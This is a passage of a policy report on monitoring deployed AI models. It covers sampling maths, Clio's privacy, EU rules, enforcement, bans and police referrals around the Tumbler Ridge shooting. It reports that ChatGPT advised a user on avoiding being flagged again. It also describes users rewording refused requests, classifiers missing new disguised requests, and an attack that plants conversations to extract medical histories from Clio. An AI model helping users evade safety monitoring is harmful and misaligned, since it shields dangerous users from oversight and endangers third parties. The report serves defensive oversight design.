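When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor private copies, though large cloud companies that run the model for others still have logs. One NIST participant said open-weight models were "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of use, as the Code suggests, but it can't calculate a rate from what it finds because it doesn't know the total number of conversations. Checks before release are therefore more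 important for these models, since monitoring can't make up for a mistake.

When an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, uses several services, each service logs only its own part of the work. A recruitment agent might read applications in one company's mailbox, look up candidates on the web, update a database elsewhere and email the rejections. Researchers have proposed agent identifiers, labels that an agent would present to every service so that investigators could match the logs. Rao and colleagues report that there is no mature standard for these identifiers yet, and that timestamps and activity details could expose the user even if the identifier doesn't. Watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output that show where it came from, are another option, but hostile users can often remove them from text.

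A monitoring plan should state what share of traffic its checks can't reach. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a model has few problems or its problems occur in traffic that isn't checked.

### How many conversations to check, and how often

If a kind of event occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is very close to e^(−*pn*). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, the developer needs to bring that down to 5%, which happens when *pn* is about 3. The sample must therefore contain about 3/*p* conversations. (Tests before release follow the same arithmetic in reverse, which is where the earlier bound of 3/*n* came from.)

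| How often the event occurs | Events per day in 100 million conversations | Random sample for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time needed at 100,000 sampled per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | About 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 3 million | 30 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 300 million | About 8 years |

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that at this scale, events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use. The one-in-a-million event in the table happens a hundred times a day. If those events are conversations in which the model gives real help with a pathogen, about 3,000 will have happened by the time the company has a 95% chance of having seen one.

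Measuring how often an event happens is much harder than seeing it once. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the developer needs to find roughly 100 events. For a one-in-a-million event, that means monitoring about 100 million conversations, or a full day's traffic.

Reading 3 million conversations at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, a year's work for about 25 people, so an automated classifier has to screen them first. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will pick out about 3,000 harmless ones along with the three real cases. A reviewer could read those in about 50 hours, but nearly all of them will be innocent people's conversations.

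Targeted sampling greatly reduces the number of conversations that need checking. Suppose the classifier gives each conversation a risk score, and the riskiest 1% contain 90 of the day's 100 events. The event occurs in about one in 11,000 of those 1 million conversations, so a random sample of about 33,000 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one. Random sampling from all conversations would need 3 million, about 90 times as many.

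Targeted sampling distorts the count of violations because the sample no longer resembles the whole. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a correction for this on a platform of "Pins". The risk score affects only an item's chance of selection. A language model separately judges whether the item breaks the rules, and staff check its judgements against human decisions because its behaviour can drift. Each item is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

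In the developer's case, a sample of 100,000 from the risky 1 million conversations has a one-in-ten chance of including any given conversation, so each event found there counts as 10. Finding nine would give the correct estimate of 90. A second sample of 100,000 from the other 99 million has only a 1-in-990 chance of including any given conversation. It would include one of the remaining ten events on about one day in a hundred, and on that day the estimate would jump by 990. The estimate of the total is right on average, but it is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

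Those ten events matter because they are the ones the classifier doesn't detect. A new way of disguising a request about pathogens would first appear among them. A developer that drops random sampling because targeted sampling finds more misuse will get steadily better at catching the kinds it already knows about, but not new ones. It needs both kinds of sampling and should report their results separately.

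How often to check depends partly on these calculations, since a smaller daily sample means a longer wait. There is little agreement beyond that. Rao and colleagues list the right cadence for monitoring as an open question, and one participant asked whether "continuous" really meant continuous. Stelling and colleagues found that one of the two frameworks that scored highest for checking safeguards promised monitoring "on a reasonable cadence" without defining it. Checks at fixed intervals are easy to audit, but alone they would miss the days when trouble is most likely, so the plan should also include checks triggered by events such as a new model version, a new tool or a large new group of users.

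### Analysing logs without exposing users

Many conversations with deployed models are about illness, money or family, so developers have looked for ways to learn from them without having staff read them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes the best-documented system, Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. A small language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups below a minimum size, such as 50 conversations. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group. Another model then grades each summary for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher is acceptable.

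This works well for common patterns, such as a growing number of people asking about drug doses in Spanish. It works badly for rare ones because the minimum group size is meant to remove them. To form a group of 50 from a one-in-a-million event, the system would on average have to process 50 million conversations, half a day's traffic, and then put all 50 relevant ones in the same group. Rao and colleagues cite the system's designers as saying that it also can't definitively determine what users intend or directly observe the full effects on society.

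Clio's privacy protection is also incomplete. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio on a mix of invented medical conversations and real ones from a public dataset. They assumed an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and who could add conversations to the data. The attacker recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost always right when claiming to have found it. The model that grades summaries for privacy missed major leaks.

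Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it opened the system to some outside researchers and published summaries from the pilot. Outside auditors tried to identify users and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider attackers who plant conversations. Their own experiment doesn't show that anyone's history has leaked, because they never attacked the live system and fewer people were vulnerable when the dataset was larger. It does show that a company shouldn't describe these summaries as anonymous without qualification. Some other systems offer mathematical guarantees by limiting how much any one conversation can affect the published result, but this tends to blur small groups even more.

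A broader objection is that monitoring is surveillance, however carefully a company does it. Stein and Dunlop compare an extreme form of scanning chats for state-backed hackers with the much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages on people's own phones. They also mention an argument for limiting the monitoring of use to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

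That limit would protect ordinary users, but it would also hide the Spanish dosing errors, since many of the people asking such questions are patients at home. Stein and colleagues point out that developers already analyse conversations to find misuse, mostly by automated means. This shows that the practice is established, but not that users would accept it. A stronger answer is to separate quality checks from misuse detection. If the company draws a sample to check the quality of medical answers, it can promise not to use that sample against the people in it, with a narrow written exception for danger to life. Users then have less reason to fear checks that exist for their benefit. The company can't make the same promise when it looks for misuse, which is why rules on penalties and appeals matter.

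How long to keep logs involves a similar trade-off. A company that samples 100,000 conversations a day will take ten days on average to find a one-in-a-million event. If it deletes its logs after a week, there is about a 50% chance that the earliest examples will be gone before staff know to look for them. Deleting them after 30 days reduces that chance to about 5%. Keeping everything for years would help investigators, but it would also expose more conversations to hackers and court orders. The Code requires signatories to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, but not to keep every conversation. A sensible compromise is to delete ordinary logs after about a month and keep only the conversations that a reviewer has confirmed as evidence of a fault or a violation.

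### The EU's two monitoring duties

The most detailed official text on monitoring models is Measure 3.5 of the Code. It has two main purposes. Signatories collect information to judge whether a systemic risk might no longer be acceptable, and to decide whether they must update their Model Report, the file on a model's risks that they give to the AI Office. The measure gives eleven examples of methods, which fall into three groups by source:

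| Source | Methods |
|---|---|
| People who use the model or feel its effects | User feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; rewards for finding flaws; regular talks with affected groups |
| The outside world | Searches of software repositories, malware, forums and social media; public evaluations and leaderboards; support for independent research |
| The developer's own records | Privacy-preserving logs and metadata; breaches of usage rules and the incidents that follow; hidden reasoning |

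Signatories have to consider these examples but don't have to use them, so a company could consider all eleven and adopt three. It does have to monitor the model inside its own products and give outside evaluators free access.

The measure has some force because signatories must act on what they find. They must assess risk continuously, with monitoring as one of the inputs. If they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for calling the risks acceptable has been materially undermined, they must update the Model Report and repeat the full assessment. Such grounds can include near misses and material changes in how people use the model. If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and, as necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. It must give any update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The measure is weaker on the update itself,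 which is due only within "a reasonable amount of time", so a developer's own plan should set a specific deadline for it.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act places a separate duty on companies that supply high-risk systems such as the CV-screening tool. The developer has this duty only if it sells such a tool itself. The supplier must set up and document a monitoring system, based on a written plan and in proportion to the risks. It must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime and, where relevant, examine how the AI system interacts with others. The aim is to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements and to find out when it needs correcting.

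| | Code, Measure 3.5 | AI Act, Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of the most capable models who sign the Code | Suppliers of high-risk systems |
| Question to answer | Are the systemic risks still acceptable? | Does the system still meet the Act's requirements? |
| Plan | No separate plan named | Written plan in the technical file |
| Data | Eleven example methods | Data from deployers and other sources |
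| Main gap | No deadline between noticing a problem and updating the report | No binding list of what a plan contains |

Article 72 originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The European Union dropped that requirement in the AI Omnibus, arguing that suppliers needed flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools begin. Suppliers of products, such as medical devices, that already have monitoring plans under other EU laws may include the AI plan in those.

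The start date of the duty is somewhat uncertain. The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules, but not the chapter containing Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* treats monitoring as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. That is a little odd, because suppliers would be monitoring compliance with requirements that don't apply yet. The CV-screening tool probably still has until December 2027.

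Article 72 affects the developer of the underlying model indirectly. Companies that build hiring tools on the model will need data from the developer. The developer will find these requests much easier to answer if it already labels its traffic by type of use.

### Naming an owner

Someone must be responsible for the plan, and their bonus shouldn't depend on the model's sales. Under the Code, a head of research or product owns the risks, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how the company manages them. This second executive is not allowed to run research or product development. A board committee oversees both executives, and internal auditors report to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate. Signatories that adopt the whole structure are presumed to meet this part of the Code.

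The second executive should own the monitoring plan. That executive can do little without staff, and Rao and colleagues found that organisations struggle to hire qualified people and that human reviewers can't keep up with rapid growth in use. The executive therefore needs a budget that grows with traffic and the authority to restrict a feature without first asking the head of product.

### Fixing the findings that force action

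A company that decides what counts as alarming only after seeing the results can usually find a reason to wait. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted companies to establish a baseline first and then set thresholds for departures from it. The Code similarly calls for measurable risk tiers with a safety margin.

Random variation makes it hard to choose an alarm threshold. Suppose that pharmacists grade 5,000 Spanish dosing answers a week and normally find dangerous errors in two per thousand, or about 10 a week. An alarm set at 12 errors would go off by chance in about 30% of weeks, while one set at 20 would go off by chance about once in five and a half years. If an update doubled the error rate, the alarm set at 20 would have about a 53% chance of going off in the first week and a 95% chance of going off within four weeks. If the rate tripled, the chance of it going off in the first week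 would be about 98%.

Four weeks is a long time for patients to receive bad advice. The company can shorten that period by grading more answers, which is cheap for a company of its size. Grading 5,000 answers at two minutes each takes about 167 hours, roughly a week's work for four full-time pharmacists.

For pathogens, the threshold should be a single confirmed case of the model giving real help, because even one is serious enough to act on. The plan should specify how quickly someone must examine the case and close the gap that allowed it.

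### A specimen clause

A vague commitment would run like this:

> We monitor our models on an ongoing basis after deployment and take appropriate action where we identify risks.

No auditor could show that a company had broken it. Here is a version that one could check:

> Our Chief Risk Officer, who has no role in research or product, owns our monitoring plan. Each week we will check at least 750,000 conversations drawn at random from those we store, and at least 100,000 drawn from those our classifiers rate as high risk. Pharmacists will also grade 5,000 answers about drug doses in each of our five most used languages. If they find 20 or more dangerous errors in one language in one week, we will within 72 hours replace such answers in that language with advice to ask a pharmacist or doctor. We will restore normal answers only when a corrected version makes 14 or fewer dangerous errors on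 5,000 fresh questions. If a reviewer confirms that the model gave real help with a biological weapon, we will fix the fault or restrict the feature within 24 hours. We will delete sampled conversations after 30 days, except those that a reviewer has confirmed as evidence of a fault or violation. Each quarter we will publish the size of every sample, each threshold crossed, what we did about it and when, and the share of our traffic that these checks could not cover. If we miss a weekly check, we will not release a new model version until we have completed it.

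The random sample will include 3 million conversations in four weeks, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once. With five languages, the dosing alarm would go off by chance about once a year. The company can accept this because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary referrals while staff run a new test. A model with the normal error rate would pass that test about 92% of the time, and one with double that rate would pass about 10% of the time.

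## Enforcing usage policies, from detection to ban, appeal or police referral

Sometimes monitoring shows that the model is working as intended but a customer is misusing it. Suppose a user asks the same developer's model to write an email from a bank's security team telling customers to confirm their passwords. The user may be a fraudster, or may work for the bank and want to test whether colleagues fall for it. The developer has to judge which is more likely, usually without asking. A mistake either lets a criminal continue or cuts off an innocent customer, and when the subject is violence it can send police to someone's home.

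### From automatic flag to human reviewer

The model may refuse a request that breaks the rules, but refusals are inconsistent. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news summary of evidence to a British public inquiry into a 2024 knife attack on children, reports a test by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism. In that test, ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80%. Users can also reword a refused request, so developers run separate systems that look for rule-breaking whether or not the model refused.

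OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes one such process. Automated tools search for signs of a violation using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, the exchanges around it and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. This context would settle most cases like the bank email. One template and a question about staff training look harmless, unlike 400 versions in an hour, each addressed to a different customer.

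Serious violations are so rare that most of what a detector flags is harmless, and reviewers can't read it all. Suppose a developer has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are serious violations. Its detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. A second automated check then sends reviewers 90% of the real violations it receives and 1% of the false alarms.

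| Stage | Real violations | Harmless conversations | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% |

A detector that sounds accurate therefore produces about 111 false alarms for every real case. Reading all its flags at five minutes each would take about 8,400 hours a day. The second check leaves reviewers with about 1,810 conversations a day, which take about 150 hours to read. At six hours of reading per shift, that requires 25 people on duty every day of the week. Together, the two checks miss 190 serious violations a day.

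These figures assume that the two checks err independently, so a harmless conversation wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. In practice, checks tend to share weaknesses. If both misclassify crime fiction as crime planning, the second might pass 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, and the daily reading would grow to about 900 hours. A developer should measure the second check on conversations that the first has already flagged, because testing it on ordinary traffic will overstate its accuracy on the flagged ones.

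Human reviewers make mistakes too, even when they are careful. If they misjudge one case in twenty, each day they will dismiss about 40 real violations and act against about 50 innocent users, which adds up to over 18,000 innocent users a year.

### Choosing an action

Once a reviewer has confirmed a violation, the developer can choose from a ladder of responses:

| Action | When it fits | How it can go wrong |
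|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | A single doubtful request | The user rewords it |
| End the conversation | The user keeps returning to a harmful aim | The user starts a new one |
| Warn, or suspend for a day | A first or minor violation | A serious offender becomes more careful |
| Limit the account, for instance by cutting off web access | Strong suspicion without proof | An innocent user loses features without knowing why |
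| Ban | A confirmed serious violation | The user returns with a new account |
| Tell the police | A credible danger to someone | Police investigate a harmless person |

OpenAI added several enforcement steps in late 2026. Users who try to generate sexual images of children will see a warning that directs them to specialist help, and OpenAI will suspend them for 24 hours (*OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, The Indian Express, 2026). It permanently bans users who try repeatedly. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations that show a fixation on violence. If it ends several with the same user, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account (*OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, in French).

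The general rules are looser. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists actions the company "may" take and says it considers the law, the severity of the violation and the user's history. A checkable policy would set a minimum action and a deadline for each kind of violation. Reviewers could still be stricter, as long as they recorded why.

If one recruiter misuses the CV-screening tool, banning the software company that provides it would cut off every recruiter who uses it. The developer can instead require business customers to attach a coded label to each user's requests, so that it can block that recruiter's label and tell the company why. It would ban the company only if the company ignored repeated warnings or was itself breaking the rules.

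### Notice and appeal

Users can't contest a decision without knowing what it was about, so a useful notice names the rule, the conversation and the penalty, and explains how to appeal. The main argument against such detail is that fraudsters can use it to learn what the detector looks for. To limit this, the developer can identify the conversation without revealing which signals triggered the flag. The notice requirement also needs an exception for cases in which notifying the user would endanger a possible victim or damage a police investigation.

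OpenAI's two pages differ on appeals. In the April document, the company says that people can appeal and that it reviews their appeals. On the moderation page, updated six days later, it says only that it "may" notify users with reasons and "may reassess" a decision. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives banned users an appeal form and promises a reply as soon as the company can, but sets no deadline. Some banned users can still log in to export their data.

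A quick appeal matters to someone who keeps their work in the account, and the workload is manageable. The hypothetical developer acts on about 820 cases a day, including the 50 mistakes. Even if a third of those users appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, the work would total about 90 hours a day, less than the first review. Someone who took no part in the original decision should handle the appeal, because reviewers are likely to uphold their own decisions.

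### Users who come back

A banned user can open a new account. Developers can look for returning users by comparing payment details, phone numbers, devices and patterns of use, but every method produces errors. They may mistake pupils who share a school's computers for one person, or fail to recognise a banned user who has a new phone. Collecting more identity data would improve the matches but make all users easier to identify.

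A ban also stops the developer from seeing what the person is doing. This hardly matters with a fraudster, since the main aim is to stop the scam emails, but it matters much more when the worry is what the person might do offline. A developer that bans someone for threatening violence should therefore also search for their other accounts and decide whether to refer the case to the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

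In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it, but didn't tell the police. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the company said the account didn't meet its test for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

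The user soon moved to a second account and kept it until February 2026. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based on parts of the chat history and unnamed sources, describes repeated conversations on that account about weapons and mass violence. ChatGPT also advised the user on how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI's system for spotting people who returned after a ban missed this account.

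On 10 February 2026, the user killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, five of them children, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after learning of the attack. The public learned of the June ban from The Wall Street Journal 11 days after the shooting. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

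Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the minister for AI, committing OpenAI to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary added that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria so that it could refer users who don't mention a target, a method or a date. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June.

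Outsiders could not have seen that change happen. O'Leary said only that the work with experts on the criteria happened "several months ago", and Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, asked for the exact date but got no answer. The published wording gives little sign of the change, because OpenAI still describes its test as an imminent and credible risk. Yet an attack eight months after the ban is hard to call imminent, even in hindsight. Either OpenAI now reads "imminent" very loosely, or its reviewers no longer require it in practice.

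Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported. Victims and families filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California later that month. People who were at the school filed thirty more on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

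The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders vetoed the idea. They also allege that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, as saying that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that investigators don't report to him. The wider claim of a veto has some independent support, since the Journal reported in February that worried employees had urged a referral. No court has tested any of these claims yet.

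*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported on 18 September that the company had filed dozens of motions to end the cases. Three days later, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI to recover costs such as policing, mental health care and a replacement school. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in the same U.S. court and sets out its eight claims. The first relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. No court has extended that duty to an AI company. OpenAI says the merits should be argued in British Columbia.

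The province also claims negligent undertaking, arguing that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If the claim succeeded, companies would have a stronger reason to keep such promises vague, but also to make sure staff can carry them out.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act that Canada's federal government proposed in June, would require companies to report their criteria and processes for notifying police when users pose a risk to others, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). A new commission would also issue guidelines on when services should tell the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

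The bill contains no duty to report. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, had asked for one and criticised its omission, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she also proposed Criminal Code changes to make people answerable for what AI does. As drafted, the bill would have exposed OpenAI's 2025 threshold to criticism before the shooting, but a company could apparently keep a high threshold as long as it disclosed it. The bill's effect therefore depends largely on the commission's guidelines.

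### How low the threshold for telling police should be

Companies see only part of a person's life, which is the best argument for a low threshold for police referral. Conversations that look like fantasy to a reviewer may look different to police who know about earlier threats at home or a recent gun purchase. Mother Jones reports that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a history of psychiatric hospitalisation and, according to US prosecutors, also discussed the plans with someone on the messaging platform Discord. That person has pleaded not guilty to conspiracy. Neither the AI developer nor Discord had all of this information.

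The drawback is that police will investigate many more harmless people. Suppose reviewers see 100,000 users a year who talk about violence, 20 of whom would go on to attack someone. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the rates below are invented to show the trade-off.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users reported | 30%, or 6 people | 80%, or 16 people |
| Harmless users reported | 0.5%, or about 500 people | 5%, or about 5,000 people |

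Moving to the low threshold identifies ten more attackers and exposes about 4,500 more harmless people to police attention, or 450 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that if the police made a careful phone call, but far fewer would if armed officers broke down the door. The company's choice of threshold therefore depends partly on what the police will do, which it can't control. People who fear a report may also stop talking about violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have pointed them to help.

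YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. That objection is weaker for threats of violence that a trained reviewer has already read, because there are far fewer of them. A more serious concern is that a report only helps if somebody acts on it. The Southport attacker had been referred to the government's anti-terrorism programme three times before he killed three girls, and the inquiry found that he could and should have been stopped.

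A referral to police can lead to the arrest or detention of the person reported. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) describes how OpenAI's report to the FBI led to the arrest of a man accused of threatening to kill a former girlfriend. In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations about killing his son and attacking police officers. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the man's lawyer denies the accusation and says that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the police could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged the man or was playing out a story, so referrals should include both sides of the conversation.

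Anthropic has referred at least two users to police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a man who told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and meant to kill Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic told San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and he had not been arrested by early September. The other user, a Florida woman, wrote that she would attack a sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. She said she used Claude as a diary. The offence she faces covers threats that another person may view, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. A court may therefore have to decide whether a private chat counts because staff can read it.

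Brinsa's complaint is that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet. The San Francisco case, with a gap of nearly four days that ran over a weekend to Tuesday, shows why the policies should address speed. A company that considers a threat serious enough to report to the police should be able to explain such a delay.

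The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill's unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to watch users more closely and hand more conversations to police. Companies do have an incentive to report too much, because they face consequences for failing to report an attack but rarely for reporting a harmless person by mistake. Publishing the results of referrals would expose both kinds of mistake.

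On balance, the looser criteria seem better than the old ones, provided someone trained in threat assessment makes the judgement. The main test should be whether the threat is credible. Imminence is a poor condition because a company that plans to ban the user may see nothing more from them afterwards. In doubtful cases, the company could take a middle course and show the conversation to an outside expert without the user's name. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, says talks between OpenAI and the government reportedly covered protocols for Canadian experts to assess flagged conversations. The clinic noted at the time that OpenAI hadn't yet explained how it would meet its commitments.

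### What developers publish about enforcement

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts worldwide in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 decisions, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). The number of bans was nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months, and the page doesn't explain the rise. It could reflect more abuse, better detection or a wave of fake accounts. Anthropic also bans people who open accounts in countries it doesn't serve, so the total isn't a count of dangerous users.

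Readers also cannot calculate an error rate from it. Anthropic overturned about 11% of appealed decisions, but those reversals amount to only 0.4% of all bans. The first figure probably overstates the share of wrongful bans, because innocent users have more reason to appeal. The second understates it, because some innocent users give up. The two rates would imply between 42,000 and 1.2 million wrongful bans out of 11.4 million.

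OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material for the same half-year. The figures don't include bans, appeals or referrals to police about violence. In October, OpenAI said separately that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. Rijo points out that the company didn't break these down by country, say how many led to arrests or give an earlier quarter for comparison. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including particular figures.

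OpenAI already uses a better format to report requests from the police. For the second half of 2025, it reported receiving 10 emergency requests and disclosing data in response to one. It could report its own referrals in the same way, giving the number it made and how many led to charges, to help for the person concerned, or to nothing.

Both companies also publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how activity on a banned account, linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, revealed a covert influence campaign. It also explains that such groups may use several companies' models, so one developer's ban may only move the work elsewhere. These reports help other companies recognise the same methods. But each developer picks its own examples, so readers can't learn from them how often it fails to stop misuse.

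The EU requires much more of social networks and other online platforms, but its law on online services, the Digital Services Act, also applies in part to chatbot companies. Anthropic reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude. OpenAI said its 2024 report covered its search tool and ChatGPT accounts terminated for content-related violations. How far the Act applies to private conversations with a chatbot is still unsettled.

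| Figure | What the Digital Services Act requires | Anthropic's worldwide page | OpenAI's worldwide page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Number, by type of violation and how the company detected it | Total only | None |
| Appeals | Number, outcomes and median time to decide | Number and reversals | None |
| Mistakes by automated tools | Indicators of accuracy and possible error rate | None | None |
| Time to act | Median time to act on users' reports of illegal content | None | None |
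| Repeat offenders | Number of suspensions for frequent, clearly illegal content | None | None |

The Act also gives users rights that neither company promises worldwide. A hosting service must normally give a specific reason when it suspends an account. Larger platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and may not decide complaints by software alone. If the complaint fails, the user can take it to an independent dispute body. Services don't have to give reasons to spammers who send deceptive commercial messages in bulk, which addresses most of the concern that explanations would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection.

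The Act sets a lower threshold for police referrals than OpenAI does. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it suspects that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime that threatens a person's life or safety, even if it doesn't judge the risk imminent. This duty would make a strong template for AI developers, but the Act doesn't require companies to publish figures on these reports. A law modelled on it should, so that the public can tell whether a suspicion-based duty sends the police more reports than they can handle.

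The missing figures would take little work to produce. Each quarter, a company can have a second team review 1,000 randomly chosen bans without seeing the original decisions. This would take roughly 83 hours, and if 6% of the bans were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. To measure repeat offending, staff can open test accounts that imitate banned users and count how many the system catches. Missed violations are harder to measure, but a company can estimate them roughly by running a more careful model than the live detector on the random sample in the monitoring plan.

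### A specimen clause

A vague version might read:

> We take violations of our usage policy seriously. We may suspend accounts or contact law enforcement where appropriate, and users may contact us if they disagree.

A version that an auditor could check would be:

> Our Chief Risk Officer is responsible for enforcing our usage policy. A trained reviewer will read every conversation flagged by both of our automated checks within 24 hours, or within one hour if it suggests violence against a person. We will suspend an account within 24 hours of confirming fraud. We will tell the user which rule and which conversation led to the decision, unless this would endanger someone or the police ask us in writing to wait. A reviewer who took no part in the decision will settle each appeal within seven days. If we are late, we will restore the account with limits until we decide, except where we have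 found a danger to life. We will tell the police when a reviewer trained in threat assessment finds a credible risk of serious violence to another person, even if the user has named no target, method or date. We will do so within four hours of that finding and send both sides of the relevant conversations. Only the Chief Risk Officer may overrule the reviewer, and must send written reasons to the board's safety committee within two days. Whenever we ban someone for threatening violence, we will search for their other accounts that day and every week for a year. Every six months we will publish the number of bans by reason, the error rate in a random sample of 2,000 bans, the median time from flag to action, the number and results of appeals, the share of test accounts that our search for returning users caught, the number of police referrals by country and known outcome, and how often the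 Chief Risk Officer overruled a reviewer.

The rule on overruling addresses the central dispute in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. It leaves a dated record of who decided and why, and keeps the decision away from executives responsible for the company's reputation. Weekly searches for a year would have given the developer more than 30 chances to find a second account in the eight months before the attack, although their success would have depended on how well the matching worked. Restoring accounts when appeals are decided late would let some fraudsters back in, which gives the company a reason to hire enough reviewers.

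## Deciding what counts as an incident and reporting it in time

Incident rules require a developer to report on its own model, often before it knows what went wrong and usually to an authority that can penalise it. An incident is an event in which a model caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have done so but didn't. If a model breaks into a hospital's network and a patient dies, that is clearly an incident, but laws differ on whether a break-in that hurts nobody counts as one.

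Compulsory reporting is recent. In July 2025 only China and the EU had it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). By January 2027 the three US states will have it too.

### What the EU and the three states require

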